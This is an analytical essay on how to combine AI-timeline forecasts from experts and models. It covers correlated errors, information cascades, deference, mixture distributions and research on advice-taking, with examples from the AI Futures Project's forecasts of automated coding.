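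The formula assumes that the experts are equally good. If they aren't, an extra expert can add nothing. If a blogger takes Kokotajlo's date and shifts it slightly at random, his error is Kokotajlo's error plus noise, so anyone who already has Kokotajlo's date should give the blogger's a weight of zero. More generally, if the better expert is typically wrong by three years and the worse one by six, the worse one adds nothing once their errors have a correlation of 3/6, or 0.5. Above that, the best weight on the worse expert is negative, though a forecaster would need to know the correlation very well before using a negative weight.

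Nobody can measure r for forecasts of AC, because nobody yet knows how wrong they are, so a forecaster has to judge it. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler compared ways of getting people to estimate correlations in *Assessing dependence* (2000), and found that directly stated correlations varied less than those derived by other methods. Training and experience with the quantities helped somewhat, and averaging the results of several methods could also help. A forecaster can think of r as the fraction of the experts' error variance that comes from things they share. If half of what could go wrong with ten engineers' forecasts would go wrong for all of them at once, r is 0.5.

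The exact value of r often matters less than whether the experts share anything substantial. Raising r from 0 to 0.2 reduces ten experts to the equivalent of 3.6 independent ones, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 only reduces the equivalent number from 1.8 to 1.2.

### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

The effective number also helps with combining probabilities. Suppose each expert's statement has the same likelihood ratio, L. If the experts have entirely separate evidence, the forecaster should multiply her odds by L once for each of them. If they all have the same evidence, she should multiply by L once. For the cases in between, when the evidence is roughly normally distributed:

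new odds = old odds × L^(effective number)

If the experts' likelihood ratios differ a little, L is their geometric mean. This is one way to handle partial overlap, which Easwaran and colleagues left unresolved.

Correcting for shared evidence makes a large difference for company researchers. Suppose seven researchers at one company say that AC is near, and that selection has reduced the likelihood ratio of each statement to 1.4. A forecaster who starts at 30% and treats the statements as independent ends at 82%. If their correlation is 0.8, the seven researchers count as only 1.2 independent ones, and she ends at 39%. Hearing from just one of them would have moved her to 38%.

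Separate evidence calls for the opposite correction, which is to move the pooled probability further from the neutral answer than the average. This is called extremising. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, by Strueder and Windschitl, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether the Seattle Seahawks, an American football team, will have a winning season. An offensive scout and a defensive scout will tell her more than two offensive scouts. If the offensive and defensive scouts both started at 50%, each now says 70%, and their evidence is fully separate, she should say 84%. Two scouts who had watched the same players would justify little or no extremising.

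Ville Satopää and colleagues developed formulas that average forecasters' log odds and then scale up the result. They use past questions with known answers to estimate how much to scale it. Forecasts of AC have no such history, and a scaling factor that worked for questions about elections might be too large for a group whose members all read the same few reports.

Shared evidence can also pull an average towards one date. Suppose a hundred forecasters all know of a public trend that points to 2028. Each also has private evidence, which on average points to 2032. If each gives the two equal weight, the group's average is 2030. The public trend then gets half the weight, although it is a single piece of evidence that everyone has counted. The private evidence of a hundred people should probably outweigh it.

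Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed asking people to also guess the average of everyone else's estimates. In the example, a forecaster knows that the others have also seen the trend, and her best guess at their private evidence is her own estimate. The guesses therefore average 2029, halfway between the trend's 2028 and the group's average estimate of 2030. Since the estimates are a year later than the guesses, the private evidence must point to a later date than the trend does. Adding that year to the group's average gives 2031, which is closer to 2032. Surveys of AI timelines could easily add this question, though respondents who misjudge what their colleagues think would distort the correction.

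### Whether people notice that advice overlaps

In most of the earlier experiments that Strueder and Windschitl review, people paid little attention to whether their advisers relied on the same information. One explanation is that people focus on what they can see, such as how extreme the advice is and whether the advisers agree, and neglect how the advisers arrived at it.

Strueder and Windschitl made the overlap very obvious. They asked 241 online participants to judge the chances that two tennis players, whom the organisers had paired at random, would win a doubles match. Two scouts gave forecasts one after the other. In some trials both scouts had watched both players, and in others each scout had watched a different player. In the trials that mattered, the scouts always agreed, for example by both saying 70%. Participants rated the pair's chances on a nine-point scale after each forecast.

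After hearing the second scout, participants moved towards the extreme by an average of 0.38 points when the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 points when they had the same evidence. This difference was clear only when the scouts were optimistic. In a second experiment, with 238 participants and scouts who disagreed slightly, the average moves were 0.36 and 0.22 points. So people can notice overlap, but the difference is small. If the nine points were evenly spaced probabilities, two fully independent forecasts of 70% would justify a move of about one point. Participants also moved when the scouts had watched the same players, which would be correct only to the extent that the second scout might have judged those players differently.

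Participants also moved further after hearing words than after hearing numbers. In the first experiment, the average move was 0.45 points when both scouts used phrases such as "rather likely" and 0.15 when they used percentages. But participants were no better at noticing overlap when they heard numbers. So a person who hears several researchers say that automated research is "likely soon" may become more confident than if each had said 70%, whether or not the researchers all have the same reason. Unlike the participants, who knew exactly what each scout had watched, readers of AI forecasts usually have to guess what evidence each expert has seen.

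### Information cascades

People who start with different evidence can end up with overlapping evidence because they listen to each other. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) described an extreme case, the information cascade, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when people have good reason to follow those who spoke before them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

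Suppose forecasters take turns saying publicly whether AC will arrive by 2030. They all start at 50%, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. The first forecaster follows her evidence and says yes. If the second forecaster's evidence also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we assume he follows his own and says no.

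Now suppose both have said yes. The third forecaster can work out that both had evidence for yes, which makes the odds 4 to 1. If her own evidence points to no, it halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she still says yes. She would have said yes either way, so the fourth forecaster learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position she was in.

After a hundred people have said yes, the public record contains only two people's evidence, so the probability of AC by 2030 is 80%. A listener who treated just the first ten answers as independent would put it at 99.9%. One cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, even though nobody in it has been foolish or dishonest.

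Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held one marked "a" and two marked "b". They chose an urn at random without telling the participants which. The participants took turns privately seeing one ball from it and then guessing the urn aloud, and they earned cash for a correct guess. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible. In some rounds the first few balls were misleading, and a chain of people guessed the wrong urn.

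The participants could only name an urn, but AI forecasters can give probabilities, which should prevent a strict cascade. The third forecaster says 89% when her evidence supports the first two and 67% when it doesn't, so the fourth can tell which way her evidence pointed. But listeners can still double count evidence if they don't know who has heard whom. If all three forecasters have evidence for yes, and each takes the earlier answers into account, they say 67%, 80% and 89%. The last figure already includes all the evidence, but an outsider who multiplies the odds of all three gets 98%. If they had given independent impressions, each would have said 67%, and multiplying the odds would have given the correct 89%.

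### How many people are behind the timelines?

Clarke was concerned about this kind of double counting in 2022. He suspected that AI timelines all came from about ten people. If so, those ten and everyone repeating their views would together count as at most ten independent experts. If the ten also correlated at 0.5, they would count as 1.8 independent experts.

Clarke's main worry was that people would hold their timelines too firmly. Someone who hears the same median from twenty acquaintances may not make her own forecast more extreme, but she will be slower to change it when new evidence arrives. She may also conclude that the community has mostly answered the question. Clarke thought groups of people who mostly talk to each other could converge on similar dates without good reason. *Tools for deferring gracefully* likewise lists information cascades and a false sense that a question is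 settled among the dangers of deference. It also acknowledges that people must defer on most questions because there are too many to study.

One of Clarke's readers recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said many smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had also heard it from smart people, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The reader no longer remembered what the threshold was, but recalled that AI reached it about a year later. Hassabis was right and presumably had good evidence, but the dozen people would have added almost nothing to his word whether he was right or wrong.

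Clarke's October 2022 survey aimed to identify the sources. The analysis counted how often respondents named each person, and also gave three points to a respondent's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. Adding the points changed the order slightly but not the overall picture. The analysis also grouped sources that relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Cotra's "Bioanchors" report made up an Open Philanthropy cluster, named after the grantmaking organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, made up another, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster of his own.

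The survey has limits besides self-selection and its vague definition of having a view of one's own. It asked respondents to rank the people they deferred to but not how much weight they gave each one, so a respondent who relied on Cotra for nearly everything looked the same as one who slightly preferred her. It also didn't record whom those people deferred to in turn. As a commenter on the results noted, some of the less popular sources probably deferred to people in the main clusters, so the true number of sources may have been smaller than it appeared.

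The survey is now four years old, and some of its main sources have since named sources of their own. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and similar engineers at Redwood Research, where he works, and at METR. She thinks they understand the key arguments as deeply as she does and have much more hands-on experience with frontier AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo also relied on Greenblatt for two numbers in one of Kokotajlo's own models. Someone who averages Cotra, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt in 2026 may therefore be counting some of Greenblatt's judgments three times. It would take a new survey to show how widely other people defer to him.

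### Three methods that agreed

The same problem can arise between methods. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated when AC will arrive in three ways. One extrapolates METR's time horizons, the length of the coding tasks that AI can do. Another extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The third extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The group was surprised that all three gave quite similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo was struck that they had given "basically the same answer, independently". He explained that he had only guessed the parameters and hadn't worked out the results in his head.

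The three dates didn't have to agree, because a forecaster who guesses parameters without calculating the date could easily have produced different ones. For uplift, Kokotajlo's medians were a current speedup of 2x, a speedup of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one (since 1x means no speedup). Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. With a current speedup of 1.04x, which he considers something like a lower bound, the same calculation would have given the spring of 2030.

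"Independently" is still too strong, because one person chose the parameters for all three methods and already had a view of when AC would arrive. The group admitted in a footnote that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, though it had done its best not to look at results while choosing parameters. It also said Lifland had looked at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters. Lifland's choices are relevant to Kokotajlo's results because Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time. Anthropic's staff surveys had suggested about 3.5 months, but Lifland and Greenblatt's sense that it was longer helped bring him to five. With 3.5 months, the simple calculation gives November 2027, half a year earlier than with five.

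The methods also rely on the same model. Each method sets the level of AI capability needed for AC, and the model then projects when capability will reach that level. If the model is wrong about the growth of computing power, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. Halstead, the third forecaster, noted that some of the model's input data were rough and hadn't changed since December.

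The spread between the three methods' dates reflects only the errors they don't share, so dates that fall close together could all be accurate or could all share a large mistake. If the methods' errors correlate at 0.7, which is only a guess, the three together provide as much information as 1.25 independent methods.

Kokotajlo mentioned a fourth line of evidence. If events continued at 75% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He called this another interesting convergence. But AI uplift is one of the quantities the group uses to judge the pace, and he could choose between the two percentages after seeing the other results.

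The agreement does show that Kokotajlo's beliefs about time horizons, uplift and revenue fit together. If revenue had pointed to 2035, he would have had to explain why, so the lack of conflict is some evidence for his forecast. He responded in proportion, becoming slightly more confident than the model and moving AC one month earlier because of the comparison with AI 2027. In a stronger test, a different forecaster would use each method and set its parameters before seeing the others' results.

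### Avoiding double counting

The simplest remedy is to group experts by source and count each source once. Suppose ten engineers at one company have errors that correlate at 0.8, and an equally good outsider has entirely separate evidence. A plain average of all eleven estimates is worth 1.5 independent experts, because the engineers together get ten times the outsider's weight. Averaging the engineers' estimates first, then giving that average and the outsider's estimate equal weight, is worth 2.2. The best possible weights are hardly better, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the correlation precisely.

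Deciding what counts as one source is harder. In one of his examples of clear reporting, Clarke imagines someone who says they thought for half an hour, put their own numbers into Cotra's Bioanchors framework, and got a median of 2030. This person shares Cotra's framework but not her inputs. A forecaster could count the two as one source when considering whether the framework is wrong, and as two sources when considering which inputs are reasonable. To do so, she needs to know how the person arrived at 2030, which is why Clarke suggested asking everyone who states a timeline how they reached it.

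A group that meets to discuss timelines can collect written estimates before anyone speaks. The estimates will still rely on shared evidence where members have read the same reports, but the first speaker can't start a cascade. Members can then discuss their reasons and write a second estimate. The difference between the two shows how much the discussion moved them.

Forecasters who publish can also report a number closer to what they would believe without deferring. Greenblatt described doing this in a comment on *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay that recommends spreading one's probability over a wide range of dates. He gave maybe a 25% chance of AI fully automating AI research and development in under two and a half years, and 50% in under five. He usually states such figures somewhat closer to his non-deferring view "to avoid deference cascades". Taking other people's views into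 account would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but would also raise his probability of very short timelines. He didn't think the difference mattered much.

This practice helps readers who want to combine his figures with other people's, but only if they know about it. Someone who took the figures as his all-things-considered forecast would expect automation slightly sooner than he does. He also warned that he can't fully separate the two views, because his own comes from talking to a wide range of people.

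## Weighing experts against a model of one's own

Many forecasters have their own model as well as experts to consult. The model turns measurements such as METR's time horizons into a date for AC, and the experts may favour a different date. After correcting the experts' views for shared evidence, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give them relative to the model.

### Combining two dates

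Suppose the forecaster's model puts AC at the start of 2034 and a panel of experts puts it at the start of 2039. She thinks the model is typically wrong by three years and the panel by four, meaning that these are the standard deviations of their errors (the square roots of the error variances). She also assumes that neither is consistently early or late, and that their errors are independent. If she gives the model a weight of w and the panel the rest, the error variance of her weighted average is:

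w² × 3² + (1 − w)² × 4²

This is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to one divided by its error variance:

weight on the model = (1/3²) ÷ (1/3² + 1/4²) = 16/25 = 0.64

The combined date is late 2035, with a typical error of 2.4 years, which is smaller than either source's own.

The forecaster has to estimate the error sizes herself. The spread of the panel's answers doesn't measure the panel's full error, because it leaves out any error the experts share. If the panel usually predicts dates that are too late, she should move its date earlier before weighting it.

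Both dates also have to be answers to the same question. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. A panel that allows for slowdowns may give a later date without disagreeing about the technology.

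The formula gives the same typical error of 2.4 years whether the two dates are five years apart or fifty. A five-year gap is ordinary, because the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of five years. A gap of 15 years would suggest that the forecaster had underestimated at least one of the errors.

### When the whole model may be wrong

A typical error of three years makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its inputs are uncertain, but the structure may be wrong too. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its original method, which relied on time horizons, had "huge weaknesses". It wasn't clear which time horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did. If none does, the model's date is of very little use, even with a couple of years added.

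A forecaster can allow for this with a mixture. She gives each account of the future a probability and adds up their distributions, weighted by those probabilities. This is the linear pool again, applied to every date at once. To compare it with averaging the dates, suppose she gives 64% to the model's distribution and 36% to the panel's, and that both are bell-shaped. The variance of the mixture is:

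0.64 × 3² + 0.36 × 4² + 0.64 × 0.36 × (2039 − 2034)² = 17.3

The last term comes from the gap between the two dates, which the formula for averaging ignores.

| | Averaged dates | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | late 2035 | late 2035 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| AC before 2032 | 6% | 18% |
| AC in 2042 or later | 0.5% | 8% |

A forecaster who averages the model and the panel is treating them as two noisy measurements of one date, so each helps correct the other. If she thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which, she should use a mixture. Averaging in that case will make her far too confident that AC won't come very early or very late.

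The mixture's weights also change as time passes. The chance that AC doesn't arrive before 2036 is 25% under the model and 77% under the panel's forecast. If AC hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster's weight on the model falls from 64% to 37% by Bayes' rule.

She can have both kinds of doubt at once. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the model's structure is sound. She should use the weighted average of late 2035 if it is, but has only the panel's 2039 if it isn't. Mixing the two gives a mean of late 2036 and a standard deviation of 3.3 years, so doubting the model's structure moves her forecast about a year later and also widens it.

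### How the AI Futures authors adjust their model

The August update combined its three methods for dating AC in a weighted mixture, using weights that each author chose. The authors gave most weight to coding uplift because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift corresponds to AC and expected its growth to be closer to exponential than that of time horizons. But they also said that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and are a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue. A mixture is suitable here because these are all reasons to think one method sounder than another. However, the three methods gave similar dates, so mixing them added little width to the forecast, and the authors had to adjust the result themselves to allow for errors common to all three.

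Lifland had made such an adjustment in April 2025, when the group was forecasting a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than AC. The model's median was December 2028 and his own was 2030. He explained in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post that he had put some weight on the possibility that the model might be muddled, have a poor framework or miss important factors, and that other heuristics and models seemed to point to later dates. In July 2025, he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

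In August 2026 Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's date. He again added time to his forecast to allow for unknown errors, but less than before, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. By October the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A superhuman coder would presumably come first, in which case December 2028 was already too late and Lifland's adjustment made the forecast worse. Neither milestone has arrived, so his adjustment is not yet good evidence that forecasters should add time for unknown errors.

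Unknown errors can also make a model's dates too late. In January 2026 Lifland's forecast for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his forecast for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier. He therefore expected the time between the two milestones to be about three years shorter than in the model.

Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. Some of his reasons favored earlier dates. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, the AI model Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste, roughly the ability to choose promising experiments, and he expected more investment in hardware than he had expected in December. But he thought weaknesses in AI systems' "epistemics and alignment" might slow the growth of uplift, and that unknown unknowns should make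 the median later.

A mixture can reproduce Halstead's figures, but so can many others. If we take "nearly 90%" as 90%, here are two that work:

| Weight on a second view | Second view: AC by January 2030 | Second view: AC by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 45% | 65% |

For example, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The first row fits someone who mostly trusts the model but thinks the right probability is far lower if the model is wrong. The second fits someone who trusts the model less but whose alternative estimate is closer to it. If Halstead then found a fatal bug in the model, his probability for January 2030 would fall to 20% in the first case and to 45% in the second. Halstead stated neither a weight nor a second view, so his readers can't tell which row is closer to what he thinks.

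He was more explicit about the period from AC to TED-AI. To allow for the automation of hardware research, which the model leaves out, he capped the period in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with each of the four options equally likely. An eight-year period would therefore stay at eight years half the time and otherwise drop to five or two. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the period, in case the model had missed bottlenecks. Because he stated these numbers, readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

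### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists study this with an experiment called the judge–advisor system. A participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is:

(final answer − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 0.5 for someone who averages and 1 for someone who adopts it.

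In three studies reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave both good and poor advice less weight than their own opinions, though they could tell the difference between the two. Participants also formed views of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events. The advice for each question was an estimate chosen at random from those of 50 other students, and participants earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged less than 0.5. Advice improved their accuracy, but not by as much as it could have. Participants gave advice less weight when they knew more about history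 and when the advice was further from their own estimate.

Yaniv illustrates the procedure with one of the questions, which was about the year the Suez Canal opened (1869). In the example, a participant first answers 1905 and then receives the advice 1830. Giving the advice a weight of 0.27 would move the participant's estimate to 1885, while averaging the two years would give 1867 or 1868.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. The weight was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high-quality advice. With neutrally described advisers, people moved 35% of the way on objective questions and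 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The 55% figure is probably the better guide for AI timelines, because the arrival date of AC is also uncertain.

The true averages may be lower. The meta-analysis found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, and studies usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero rather than a negative one. An average also doesn't show how individuals respond. According to *Seeking advice*, people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. If 61 people ignored the advice and 39 adopted it completely, nobody would have combined the two, but the average weight would still be 0.39.

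The usual benchmark of 0.5 is right only when the participant and the adviser are equally accurate. *Context of advice* points out that the advisers in many experiments are experts, who deserve more than half the weight.

A forecaster who gives a single adviser too little weight loses only a little accuracy. Suppose she and her adviser are each typically wrong by four years, with independent errors. If she gives him a weight of 0.3, her final answer is typically wrong by 3.0 years, against 2.8 if she averages the two. She loses much more accuracy by underweighting several advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If eight equally good, independent advisers together still get only 0.3, the forecaster's typical error is 2.8 years. It would be 1.3 years if she weighted all nine opinions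 equally.

Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Describing the adviser's abilities may not be enough to correct this. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), Zonca, Giampino and colleagues had 89 participants judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. One adviser was as accurate as the participant, for example, and another was 20% more accurate. In the second of two experiments, participants also received descriptions of each adviser's abilities and their own. They gave better advisers more weight but still relied too much on their own judgment, and they missed the most benefit when the adviser was good. A forecaster who knows how good an expert is may therefore do better to calculate a weight than to trust her sense of how far to move towards the expert's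 forecast.

These results are a warning to forecasters who build their own models, because they know the reasons for their model's date but often know very little about why an expert chose a different one. But the experiments don't show that AI forecasters in general defer too little. The participants had made their own estimates before they saw any advice, while Clarke's concern was that many people quoting AI timelines had never formed a view of their own. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* also argues that discounting advice may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting people too much can do serious harm.

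### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In 1990 Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch published a paper on business forecasting subtitled "50% Model + 50% Manager". Combining the two is attractive because a model applies the same formula every time, while a manager can notice something the formula leaves out. If the model and the manager make different errors, some of those errors will cancel out in the average.

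Equal weights are rarely the best possible, but they are often close. In the example of the model and the panel, the best weights (0.64 for the model and 0.36 for the panel) give a typical error of 2.4 years, and equal weights give 2.5. If the forecaster wrongly believed that the panel was the better source and swapped the best weights, her typical error would be 2.8 years. Compared with using equal weights, she would lose more accuracy by swapping the weights than she would gain by getting them right.

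Weighting two sources equally is less accurate than using the better one alone if the worse one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. If a forecaster's model is typically wrong by three years, averaging it equally with a panel's forecast helps only if the panel is typically wrong by less than about 5.2 years.

People tend to give their own judgment more than equal weight. Yaniv cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts more weight than statistical ones. A forecaster can also do this without noticing if her judgment is already part of the model. The AI Futures authors choose many of their model's parameters by judgment, so if one of them averaged its output with a gut feeling about the date, judgment would get more than half the weight.

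### Weights from track records

A forecaster can estimate how wrong a source will be from its past errors, but needs many of them to do so reliably. Suppose one expert is typically wrong by three years and another by four. If the forecaster compares their errors on ten past questions each, the worse expert will look better nearly one time in five. There are no past questions about AC, so any track record has to come from forecasts of something else.

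Panels of experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute had earlier found that both domain experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

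A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only 5 of 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that the group could solve. That is a good reason not to infer a sudden leap in ability, but the experts were forecasting the best model's score, and their forecasts were clearly too low. If a panel keeps making the same kind of error, the forecaster should shift its dates earlier as well as giving it less weight. However, she can't use these results to convert an error in a benchmark forecast into years of error in the date of AC.

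Another group of forecasters did much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest to review 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most of the forecasters had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

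| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

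The forecasters were mostly close on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern. They could also give ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue, so the forecasters were overconfident about AI's effect on the market. AC depends on what companies would choose to do without, which is a reason to forecast it with a wide range.

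Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines of this kind by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily have been chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no good reason to prefer either group's dates. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch describes this disagreement over benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

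A forecast of AC's date depends on how fast AI will improve and on how much improvement AC requires. Suppose misjudging speed typically makes one expert's date wrong by one year and another's by three. If these were their only errors, the first expert should get 90% of the weight. But suppose both are also typically wrong by five years because they misjudge how much improvement is needed, and all these errors are independent. The variances of their total errors are then 1 + 25 = 26 and 9 + 25 = 34, so the first expert should get only 57%.

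Short-run accuracy is therefore useful for judging an expert's view of speed, but it should have much less effect on how much weight to give that expert's date. For example, Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters, which is a good reason to take her next one-year forecasts seriously but a much weaker reason to adopt her date for AC.

### How modest a forecaster should be

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, argued that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any equally capable person. He imagines Adam, who is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%, since neither is more likely to be right. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same. If Adam stayed above 60% because of the shape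 of the leaves, he would count that evidence twice, because his 80% already reflects it.

The inverse-variance rule leads to the same conclusion when everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent. A forecaster with nine such peers should give her own date a tenth of the weight, and less if the others are more accurate than she is. She can't use the rule to identify her peers, though, and much of the disagreement about modesty is over how she should do that.

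Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* that the modest forecaster ignores too much of what she knows about herself. She reasons that many people believe their methods are unusually good and most of them are wrong, so she is probably wrong too. But she may know that she has practised forecasting, checked her results and corrected her mistakes, which most of those people haven't done. Under Bayes' rule, she should use all of that evidence. Yudkowsky compares her to someone who concludes they have a one in three chance of being asleep because a third of people who believe they are awake are dreaming. A person who is awake usually has much better evidence than that statistic.

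Yudkowsky defers to particular people when he has reason to. He once spent about two months writing a lesson plan, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a class and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became more reluctant to disagree with her. An outsider comparing their public records at the time would have sided with him.

Lewis asks people who trust their own methods how they are better than the experts. Even if the experts are biased, the critic may have the same bias, or may know so much less that the experts are still more reliable. Someone who believes she has evidence that the experts lack should show it to them and see whether they change their minds. Until then, she should estimate how far it would change their minds, allow for her own enthusiasm, and adopt the resulting view. A forecaster with a timeline model can show it to experts fairly easily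 by publishing it.

The two positions are closer than they may seem. Yudkowsky warned in *Living in an Inadequate World* that sloppy thinkers will find institutions broken wherever they look, whether or not they are. One of Lewis's readers also pointed out that Yudkowsky's criticism wasn't aimed only at the strong form of modesty Lewis defended.

Modesty is harder to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. Lewis considers someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether explosives will soon become vastly more powerful. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A forecaster has a similar problem with AC. Company researchers know most about the newest systems, superforecasters have the best general records, and economists have studied how firms replace workers. To choose between them, she needs a view of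 what will determine when AC arrives, so she has to use her own judgment.

Lewis accepted that strong modesty works less well in such cases. He considered a modification in which people decide for themselves how the considerations fit together but defer on how much each matters. Kokotajlo did something similar in August, when he used the group's own model but partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time of uplift.

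For AC, the benchmark results are a good argument against deferring heavily to a broad panel on the speed of progress. A forecaster can also test her own model of that speed by comparing its predictions with new measurements every few months. She has no such test for how much improvement AC requires. If she disagrees with well-informed people about that, she has little evidence that her answer is better, and Lewis's equal weighting is a reasonable default.

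Heavy deference has a downside for everyone else, because if all forecasters adopted the consensus, nobody would build new models or discover that the consensus was wrong. Lewis proposed that people keep developing and publishing their independent impressions, even when they expect to be wrong, but act on their all-things-considered forecasts.

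## Finding out which inputs moved a forecast

If forecasters published their independent impressions, readers could see roughly how far other people had moved a forecast, but not which people had moved it or how much each new measurement had contributed. Attribution means dividing a change in a forecast among the inputs that caused it. How a forecaster can do this depends on what she has kept. She might have a model she can rerun, a note of what she expected each measurement to be, or only a series of old forecasts.

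### Removing one input

When a forecast comes from a model, the easiest test is to rerun the model without one input and see how far the date moves. The AI Futures Project did something close to this in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept their existing model and its parameter distributions, but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the AI-driven speedup of 1.7 they had calculated from METR's report. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Kokotajlo's August median for that milestone was around the end of 2028, so METR's figure alone moved the model's date roughly two years earlier. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo's August forecast included his own adjustments and the February date may not use his parameters.

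The group also tried adding a filter that required AI to be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This moved the date later again, because it implied slower growth than in most of the futures that reached 1.7 by November. Each filter's effect depends on which others are already applied.

Readers can't apply the test to the evidence behind METR's figure. Anthropic's redactions prevent anyone outside from removing one piece of that evidence and checking how the estimate that progress had roughly doubled would change.

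Removing inputs one at a time gives too little credit to evidence that overlaps. A forecaster might start at a 30% probability of AC by the end of 2029, then hear from company insiders and read METR's report. Either would have taken her to 50% by itself, and together they take her to 55%. Removing either one lowers her forecast by only 5 points, so the two removals account for 10 of the 25 points she gained.

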